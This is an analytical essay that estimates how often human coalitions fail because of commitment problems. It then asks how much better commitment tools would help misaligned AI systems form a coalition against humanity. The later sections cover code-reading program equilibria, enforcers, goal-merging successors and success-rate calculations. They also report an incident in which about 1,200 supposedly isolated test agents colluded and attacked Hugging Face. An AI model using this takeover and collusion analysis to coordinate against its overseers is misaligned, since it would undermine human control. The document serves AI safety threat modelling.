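Alliance records built from lists of wars leave out alliances that nobody attacked. Storm counts 178 defence alliances active at some point between 1945 and 2003. Under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, a war tested only 19 percent of them, compared with 53 percent of the 104 active before 1945. Those rules cover only wars between states, so they exclude the one time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

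With so few tests, the failure rate is very uncertain. Allies broke 86 percent of the defence pacts that were tested by war after 1945, but if they would have kept all the untested ones, no more than 19 percent of the alliances failed. The true figure probably lies between these extremes, since some of the researchers Storm cites argue that aggressors pick alliances that already look weak. It is harder to say how this selection affects the share of failures due to commitment problems, because an alliance can look weak when its members distrust each other or when they want different things.

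For cartels, researchers have disagreed even about the direction of the bias. Levenstein and Suslow thought that the cartels prosecutors catch last longer than average, because short-lived ones disappear unnoticed. Others thought that they last less long, because getting caught cuts them short. Harrington and Wei (2017) showed in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* that either can be true. In their model, a cartel has some chance each year of collapsing and some chance of being discovered. If all cartels face the same chances, discovered cartels last as long as the rest on average. If some cartels are more likely to collapse, many of those vanish before anyone finds them, so discovered cartels last longer than average. If some are easier to discover, those have shorter lives and are overrepresented in the sample, so discovered cartels last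 less long than average.

Harrington and Wei applied the model to 224 American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985. They estimated that discovered cartels last on average at most about 15 percent less or 10 percent more time than all cartels do. The durations in the cartel studies are therefore fairly reliable.

Duration data show how likely a cartel is to end in a given year, which Harrington and Wei put at 17 percent, but not how much of that chance comes from collapse and how much from discovery. According to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published opinions hold that authorities uncover between 10 and 33 percent of cartels. Harrington and Wei show that, on duration data alone, the share that escapes detection could be anything from almost none to almost all.

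To see how much this matters, suppose that each year 10 percent of cartels collapse and the authorities discover 5 percent of all cartels, whether or not they have just collapsed. Of 1,000 cartels, 100 collapse. The authorities discover 50, of which five had already collapsed and 45 end because they were caught. The authorities therefore ended 90 percent of the cartels in their files, but 100 of the 145 cartels that ended, or 69 percent, collapsed on their own.

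If cheating caused half of the collapses, it would explain 5 percent of the endings in the files but 34 percent of all endings. Half is plausible, since cheating ended six of the 13 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample that broke up without antitrust action. So although cheating ended 7 percent of the cartels in their whole sample, its share could be much higher for cartels in general.

### How far the missing cases could move the answer

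The largest gap in the record of failures is coalitions that never form. *(Re)discovering the continent* notes that fear of cheating can stop states from pursuing agreements that would benefit them all. Suppose 100 coalitions are possible and 40 form. Of those, 30 succeed, two fail because of cheating and eight fail because the members' interests diverge. Commitment problems then account for 20 percent of recorded failures, but their share of all 70 non-successes depends on why the other 60 coalitions never formed.

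| Outcome | If distrust is the main obstacle | If lack of mutual gain is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Formed and succeeded | 30 | 30 |
| Formed, then failed because of cheating | 2 | 2 |
| Formed, then failed because interests diverged | 8 | 8 |
| Never formed because of distrust | 40 | 10 |
| Never formed for lack of mutual gain | 20 | 50 |
| Commitment share of recorded failures | 20% | 20% |
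| Commitment share of all non-successes | 60% | 17% |

A historian who studied only the 40 coalitions that formed would see the same evidence in both cases. The recorded share of failures due to commitment problems is too low if distrust prevented more than 12 of the 60 that never formed, and too high if it prevented fewer.

Whether the total should include parties with nothing to gain from each other is also debatable. Excluding them raises the share of non-successes due to commitment problems to 84 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. For some purposes, such as estimating how much help better contracts would give AI systems in forming coalitions, the number of additional coalitions is more useful than either share. If binding contracts removed every commitment problem and caused no new failures, the number of successful coalitions would rise from 30 to 72 in the first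 case but only to 42 in the second.

Walter's figures for civil war negotiations show a similar spread in real data. Of every 100 negotiations, about 33 led to a settlement that the parties carried out, 29 to one that they did not, and 38 to no deal. Suppose missing enforcement explains half of the 29 failed settlements, in line with the estimate that peacekeeping halves the risk of renewed war. It then accounts for 22 percent of all 67 failures if it explains none of the 38 cases without a deal, and 78 percent if it explains all of them. These figures leave out wars in which the two sides never negotiated.

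### What the record supports for each kind of coalition

The table below shows the evidence on coalitions that did form. An empty cell means no study discussed so far supports a figure. "At most" marks an upper limit, which assumes that every member would have accepted binding terms at the start.

| Kind of coalition | How often it fails | Narrow count (share of failures) | Broad count (share of failures) | Quality of the coding |
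|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war settlements | 38–47% of signed settlements within five years | | About half | Indirect, inferred from the effect of peacekeepers |
| Military alliances | 25–50% of promises tested by war | | At most 76% | Good on what happened, weak on why |
| Coalitions during wars | About 20% of members abandon their partners | | | Good on who left, weak on why |
| Cartels in historians' case studies | | 6% | At most 31% | Detailed, but historians chose the cases |
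| Cartels convicted since 1990 | | 7–28% | | One main cause per cartel, and only cartels that were caught |
| Cartels with legal backing | | | | Good on terms and dates, no causes |
| Commodity agreements after 1945 | All 6 | At most 17% | At most 67% | Brief histories of six cases |
| Coalition governments | 61% end early | | At most 58% | Expert judgements, no category for broken promises |
| Business alliances and joint ventures | About half of joint ventures end by the sixth year | | | Mixes failures with planned sales |
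| Laboratory groups | | | | Precise, but measures lost earnings instead of failures |

In two of the rows, the columns measure failure differently. The failure rate for alliances is based on promises tested by war, while the ceiling on the broad count is based on how two-member alliances ended, mostly in peacetime. For coalition governments, the ceiling includes every early election, although some of those governments may have ended because all the partners expected to gain votes.

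The narrow column is mostly empty because few researchers record whether a partner broke terms that it still preferred to no deal. Even the cartel figures, which come closest, depend on judgement. For example, cheating was a problem in the vitamin B2 cartel, but Levenstein and Suslow attributed its end to competition from Chinese producers. Members of the organic peroxides cartel disagreed about whether the tensions of the early 1990s had only interrupted the cartel or had ended it and begun a new one. A researcher who counted two cartels would record one more failure than a researcher who counted one.

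### Why the rows cannot be averaged

The rows differ in what counts as a case and what counts as a failure. An alliance case is one state's promise in one war, while a cartel episode covers every member and may last for decades. A government can count as having ended early when only the prime minister changed. Averaging the rows would give the six commodity agreements as much weight as 81 convicted cartels and mix upper limits with estimates.

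Outside causes also differ from row to row. The opposition brings down some governments, prosecutors end most of the cartels they discover, and invaders end some alliances. A kind of coalition with many outside enemies will have a low share of failures from commitment problems even if its members cheat often. In the historians' case studies of cartels, cheating accounts for 6 percent of all failures, but about 19 percent of those that remain after leaving out failures from new competitors, wars, legal action and unknown causes.

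Koremenos avoided some of these difficulties by using one coding scheme for treaties in four subject areas. One group of coders recorded the problems each treaty had to solve, and a separate group recorded its provisions, so that researchers could test whether the problems predicted the provisions. But the results cover only treaties that states concluded, so they don't identify causes of failure. States may have solved many of the problems recorded. Just over half of the agreements in the final sample provide for monitoring, and almost half of those on economics and human rights include formal punishments.

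### A range for each count

No calculation can combine these rows, so any overall figure is a judgement. A reasonable estimate is that commitment problems account for 5 to 30 percent of recorded failures on the narrow count and 20 to 50 percent on the broad count.

The narrow range is based mostly on the cartel evidence. Its lower end is based on the 6 percent in the case histories, where researchers could best see what members were quarrelling about. The upper end is based on the 28 percent obtained by counting every voluntary amnesty application as cheating or fear of cheating. The commodity agreements fit within this range but are too few to narrow it. The share for civil war settlements might lie above it, since most failures in Walter's data came within a year, when disarming left one side exposed, but these settlements are a poor guide to coalitions whose members can survive a broken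 promise.

Civil war settlements matter more for the broad range, because its upper end depends on the estimate that peacekeepers prevent about half of the wars that would otherwise resume. The higher figures for alliances, commodity agreements and governments are ceilings, and many members would have refused binding terms. The United States kept its defence treaties vague, coffee producers that expected to grow had reason to reject permanent quotas, and Norway's governing parties wrote an exit into their agreement. The lower end of the range allows for similar refusals among cartels, whose ceiling is only 31 percent. If nearly all members would have accepted binding terms, the broad count could exceed 50 percent.

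In the laboratory games, the chance to vote for a rule of equal duties recovered 52 to 80 percent of lost earnings. These results look much higher than the two ranges because a worthwhile deal always existed in the games and no outsider could destroy it, whereas the ranges also reflect how often real coalitions fail for reasons other than commitment problems.

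## How much would better commitment help AI systems form a coalition against humanity?

Human coalitions rely on courts, hostages, reputations and the threat of retaliation, none of which binds anyone completely. AI systems might be able to commit more firmly, because they run on code that others can read and copy. How much this would help misaligned systems depends partly on what share of coalition failures commitment problems cause. For human coalitions, that share is probably 5 to 30 percent on the narrow count and 20 to 50 percent on the broad one.

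### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it.

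CliqueBot is fragile because it defects even against a program that behaves identically but has slightly different code. DupocBot instead searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that two DupocBots cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has already found one.

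CupodBot's rule looks friendlier, since it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, yet two CupodBots defect against each other. AI systems that tried to bind themselves this way could therefore fail to cooperate because of a design mistake, even if they all wanted the deal.

Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε* and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. The chain of simulations soon ends when there are two players. With three players, though, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* new ones on average, so the number keeps growing unless *ε* is at least a half. A program that cooperates unconditionally that often is easy to exploit, so this simple version would work poorly for larger coalitions.

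Reading each other's code addresses cheating and the fear of it, but it doesn't determine the terms of cooperation. Programs that can read each other can sustain almost any split that gives each player more than it would get if the others did all they could to keep its payoff low. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

Most real systems would see only part of each other's workings. Duclaux and colleagues tested the effect of partial information with eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, and found that cooperation generally increased with how much information each program had about its opponent. With full information, every population they simulated ended up cooperating completely. In about two months, language-model agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind these results, so current AI systems can already produce proofs about programs of this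 kind. But these programs are a few lines long, whereas the behaviour of a large AI model depends on billions of numbers that nobody can yet read like code. A system would also have to check that the code it was shown was the code actually running.

### Building an enforcer or a successor

Two AI systems could build a third that both can check during construction, instead of inspecting each other. They could give it control of their shared assets and instruct it to punish whichever of them breaks the agreement. This enforcer would resemble the outside guarantor of a peace settlement, except that it could not choose to withdraw. It would need enough power to overcome either system, even if one grew stronger later, and the two systems would have to agree on what counted as a breach.

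The merger that Dai proposed in *trade or merge?* goes further. A and B build a successor that maximises

*wU*_A + (1 − *w*)*U*_B,

where *U*_A and *U*_B measure how well an outcome serves each system's goals and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. They then hand over everything they own. Companies that merge have to go on supervising their managers, but Dai argues that the two systems would need to verify the successor's goals only once, while building it. This should also be easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

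After a complete handover, no separate members remain to cheat or leave. A merger could therefore prevent the failures that appear only in the broad count, as well as those in the narrow count. The handover is a weak point, because either system could secretly keep some assets. Dai also considers minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals while a trusted third party checks that they have done so. That process may stop once only two groups are left, because there is no third party to check.

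| Tool | What it could fix | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that condition on each other's code | Cheating and fear of cheating | The choice among workable deals |
| Mutual inspection | Fear of cheating, some private information | Whether the code shown is the code running |
| A jointly built enforcer | Cheating, and departures when circumstances change | Gaps in the terms, and members too strong to punish |
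| A successor with combined goals | Cheating and departures after the handover | The choice of *w*, and assets kept back |

None of these tools creates a deal where none would benefit everyone, and none protects a coalition from a stronger opponent.

### Choosing the weights

Agreeing on *w* is itself a bargaining problem. Suppose A and B can share 100 units of resources, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units, so that extra units matter less the more it has. The successor then gives A

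100 × *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

units. With *w* = 0.5, A gets 50, and with *w* = 0.6 it gets 69. If fighting would be worth the equivalent of 30 units to each, both prefer a merger at any *w* between about 0.4 and 0.6. A wants a weight near the top of this range and B wants one near the bottom, just as two states prefer opposite ends of the bargaining range before a war.

Equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on the scale each system uses to measure its goals. If A multiplied all its values by 10, its preferences would stay the same, but a successor with *w* = 0.5 would give A 99 of the 100 units. The two systems would have to agree on a common scale, and each would have a reason to exaggerate how much it cared. Inspection might expose the exaggeration but would not show which scale was fair.

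Sometimes two AIs cannot merge by giving their successor a weighted sum of their goals, because no choice of weights is acceptable to both. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagines one AI that wants at least 60 percent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 percent turned into staples. A successor that maximised a weighted sum would pursue only the goal with the better weighted chance of success, so the other AI would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that gave each goal an even chance, but standard decision theory never ranks a lottery above the better of its two outcomes. To merge on those terms, they would have to build a successor that was irrational under that theory.

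Different beliefs can also block a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe and must pay for each guess at the combination. Each values the contents at 3, has another use for the money worth 2, and is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Each would pay to try its own, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, worth 1.35, and would try neither. Both AIs would refuse to build it, even if they trusted each other completely.

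### Would AI systems find it easy to combine?

Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge into a single system because it would gain so much from cooperating. A later online discussion, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, raises the objection that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, the numerical measures of their goals that the formula needs. In that case, the claim that AIs could merge their goals is not much more plausible than the same claim about humans.

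Dai replied there that AIs that repeatedly improve themselves would probably end up with explicit, stable values, partly because such values make coordination easier, and that even without them, AIs could negotiate and build successors whose values were a compromise. Merging would then still be possible, but the case that it would be easy is weaker, because two systems that cannot state their own goals precisely will struggle to verify that a successor has the right mixture of them.

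The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that highly capable systems would inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. Binding promises would affect only some of them.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Would binding promises help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Little, because each must still agree to the terms |
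| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it | Yes, for those who sign |
| Similar histories and goals | Different or opposed goals | Only if a deal benefits everyone |
| Free communication | Limited communication | No, because they must communicate to make a deal |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others cannot observe | Yes, because a promise can replace the threat of retaliation |
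| Everyone knows these conditions | Actors lack this knowledge | Partly, if inspection reveals it |

One reply to Drexler is that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate whenever they all stood to gain. That may be true, but a system might not gain from joining a coalition against humanity, because declining may be safer and more beneficial for it.

### Experiments with contracts and code-reading

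*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and were told to maximise their own points. In some versions they could propose contracts that gave players points for particular actions, vote on the proposals, and then accept or reject the winner. In others they could propose and vote on mediators, then let the winning mediator act for them. The results below use a scale where 0 percent is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 percent is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

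| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7% |
| Changing partners whose past actions are visible | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Contracts recovered about 79 percent of what the models lost without them, close to the 80 percent in Kube and colleagues' human groups with equal gains and equal duties. Part of the remaining loss came from weaker models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, cooperation rose to almost 100 percent under repeated play, mediators and contracts. But in every version, it was still an equilibrium for every model to defect.

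Wyse and colleagues' board game was harder, because agents also had to plan routes and trade chips. Each agent played against another instance of the same model, and the two could promise to pay for each other's moves. When those promises were not binding, the agents broke 32 percent of them on average. The rate ranged from 1 percent for one model to 94 percent for another, so two copies of a model do not automatically keep their promises to each other.

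On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached their goals 61 percent of the time without a contract. They did so 79 percent of the time with contracts written as code, but only 46 percent of the time with contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during the game. The two kinds of contract covered a similar amount, but agents with ordinary-language contracts then made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. A binding agreement can therefore leave the parties worse off if they treat an incomplete one as sufficient.

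Code contracts cut the failure rate on these boards from 39 to 21 percent. On boards where only one agent needed help, the contracts raised the weaker agent's average reward by 68 percent but did not significantly raise the stronger agent's. A strong AI that expected the same result would have little reason to sign such a contract.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can tell from a program's code how it will behave. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

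In a further experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's code from the previous round. Agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. This is some evidence that openness protects against deception, but it comes from one model and two simple games. The best systems of late 2026 are far more capable than the models in these experiments and would probably be better at reading code and drafting contracts.

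But as in the experiments with people, the researchers provided the enforcement and set the payoffs so that cooperation was usually worthwhile. A real coalition of AI systems would need to enforce its own agreements.

### Agents that cooperated without contracts

AI agents have already acted together on a large scale without such tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated and pooled their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

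Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents did not free-ride and often helped others with no benefit to their own task. They also pressured each other to make sacrifices. A public goods game makes this kind of cooperation difficult, and it apparently relied on informal norms.

Shared training may be part of the explanation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that a second accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Agents with the same training may have similar goals or expect each other to reason alike, and in either case they need fewer promises to cooperate.

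But the copies in Wyse and colleagues' experiment also shared their training, and they often broke their word. One difference is that each copy was instructed to maximise its own score. Many of the agents in the July incident were stuck on similar tasks and were looking for a solution that would work for all of them, so their interests overlapped more. The overlap does not explain why some agents gave up their own chance of success, and a single incident cannot show whether shared training or the shared situation mattered more.

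Identical training can remove a conflict of interest between AI systems or create one. If two copies both want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, they want the same outcome and barely count as separate parties. If each wants the highest score for itself, their interests conflict even though their instructions are identical. Commitment tools would matter a great deal in this second case but little in the first.

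### How much would success rates rise?

Let *f* be the share of coalitions that fail, *s* the share of those failures due to commitment problems, and *e* the fraction of these that better tools would prevent. The new failure rate is

*f*(1 − *se*).

Suppose *f* is one third, about the rate at which allies failed each other in the study by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds. Suppose also that *e* is 0.8, close to the 79 percent that contracts recovered in Tewolde and colleagues' games, where commitment was the main obstacle. The success rate then rises from 67 percent to 73 percent if *s* is 0.25, and to 87 percent if *s* is 0.75.

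Better commitment would help more when a plan needs every one of several partners. If a plan needs five partners, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of keeping its commitment, all five will keep it only 13 percent of the time.

| Share of failures due to commitment problems (*s*) | One partnership holds | All five partners hold |
|---|---|---|
| No new tools | 67% | 13% |
| 0.05 (bottom of the narrow range) | 68% | 15% |
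| 0.25 | 73% | 21% |
| 0.50 (top of the broad range) | 80% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 49% |

Contracts that prevent only cheating correspond to the narrow range, while an enforcer or a merger might also prevent members from leaving when circumstances change. Within the ranges from the human record, better commitment tools would make a five-member coalition up to two and a half times as likely to hold, but it would still fail about two times in three. These figures also leave out everything the coalition's opponents might do, which could defeat it even if it held.

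The assumption that the partners choose independently matters as much as *s*. If the five partners were copies that always made the same choice, they would all keep the agreement or all break it, and the coalition would succeed 67 percent of the time without any new tools. Five independent partners would succeed less often than that even with *s* at 0.75. Similarity among AI systems could therefore matter more than their ability to make promises.

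### Harder bargaining and new coalitions

The formula covers only coalitions that would have formed anyway. Better commitment tools might also prevent some deals, because parties hold out longer for good terms when they expect to be bound by them. A system that can bind itself might commit to refusing any share below 70 percent, and if its partner did the same, no deal would be possible. But systems that can inspect each other's goals and strength may be able to hide less from each other, making agreement easier.

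Other deals would become possible for the first time because the parties no longer had to rely on trust. Let *N* be the number of coalitions that form today, *b* the fraction of these lost to harder bargaining, and *G* the number of newly feasible coalitions. The number that succeed is then

[*N*(1 − *b*) + *G*] × [1 − *f*(1 − *se*)].

Suppose 40 of 100 possible coalitions form today. The table adds one effect at a time, with invented values of 10 percent for *b* and 20 for *G*.

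| Effects included | Coalitions formed | Successes if *s* = 0.25 | Successes if *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tools | 40 | 27 | 27 |
| Fewer commitment failures | 40 | 29 | 35 |
| Harder bargaining as well | 36 | 26 | 31 |
| Newly feasible coalitions as well | 56 | 41 | 49 |

If *s* is 0.25, losing just over 9 percent of deals to harder bargaining would cancel the benefit of fewer failures. The newly feasible coalitions add more than either of the other effects. *G* is also the hardest number to estimate, because historical records contain little about coalitions that distrust prevented. The calculation assumes that new coalitions fail as often as existing ones, although partners who previously distrusted each other might have more reasons to fall out.

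### Does the human record fit AI systems?

Members of most human coalitions on record could punish a cheat later by cutting prices, refusing future help or going back to war. But a coalition against humanity might depend on a single decisive act, and a member that betrayed the others during it, or seized everything just afterwards, might never face retaliation. This danger, which is similar to the one a rebel group faces when it disarms, would make commitment problems more common than they are among cartels or allies. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, removing the chance to play again cut the average result from 59 to 7 percent.

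Suppose that out of 100 human coalitions, about 8 fail because of commitment problems and 25 fail for other reasons. If the lack of retaliation tripled the commitment failures to 25, half of the coalitions would fail, and *s* would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. With *e* at 0.8, better tools would then raise the success rate from 50 to 70 percent, a gain of 20 percentage points instead of 7. For five independent partners, it would rise from 3 to 17 percent. The tools would therefore help more than the human record suggests, but the coalition would start with a lower chance of success.

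Commitment tools would also have to work under harder conditions. A code contract that made every member act at the same moment would not determine who controlled the result afterwards. An enforcer would have to remain stronger than the most powerful member, and the members would have little chance to test it beforehand.

The same tools might help humans make deals with AI systems. Suppose a coalition of five always wins if it holds, and victory is worth 50 to each member. With no new tools, joining is worth 13 percent of 50, or about 6.6. If humans offer an AI 15 to stay out, it should accept if it thinks they are at least 44 percent likely to keep their promise. If better tools help only the coalition and *s* is 0.25, joining is worth 10.6, and the AI has to be at least 71 percent sure of the promise. If *s* is 0.75, joining is worth about 24, so an offer of 15 is too low even if the AI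 is certain that humans will keep their promise.

Humans would find it harder to make such promises credible, because an AI cannot read a person's intentions the way it can read source code. Critch and colleagues point out that one company can read another's bylaws, so institutions with published rules offer similar transparency. But people can change those rules, and a government may not be able to bind its successors. Handing over money or computing power in advance would be more convincing than making a promise about the distant future.

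A credible offer from humans to reward only the first AI to leave could also start a race to leave, as amnesty can in cartels. Whether the offer worked would depend on whether the AI systems had already bound themselves to refuse it.
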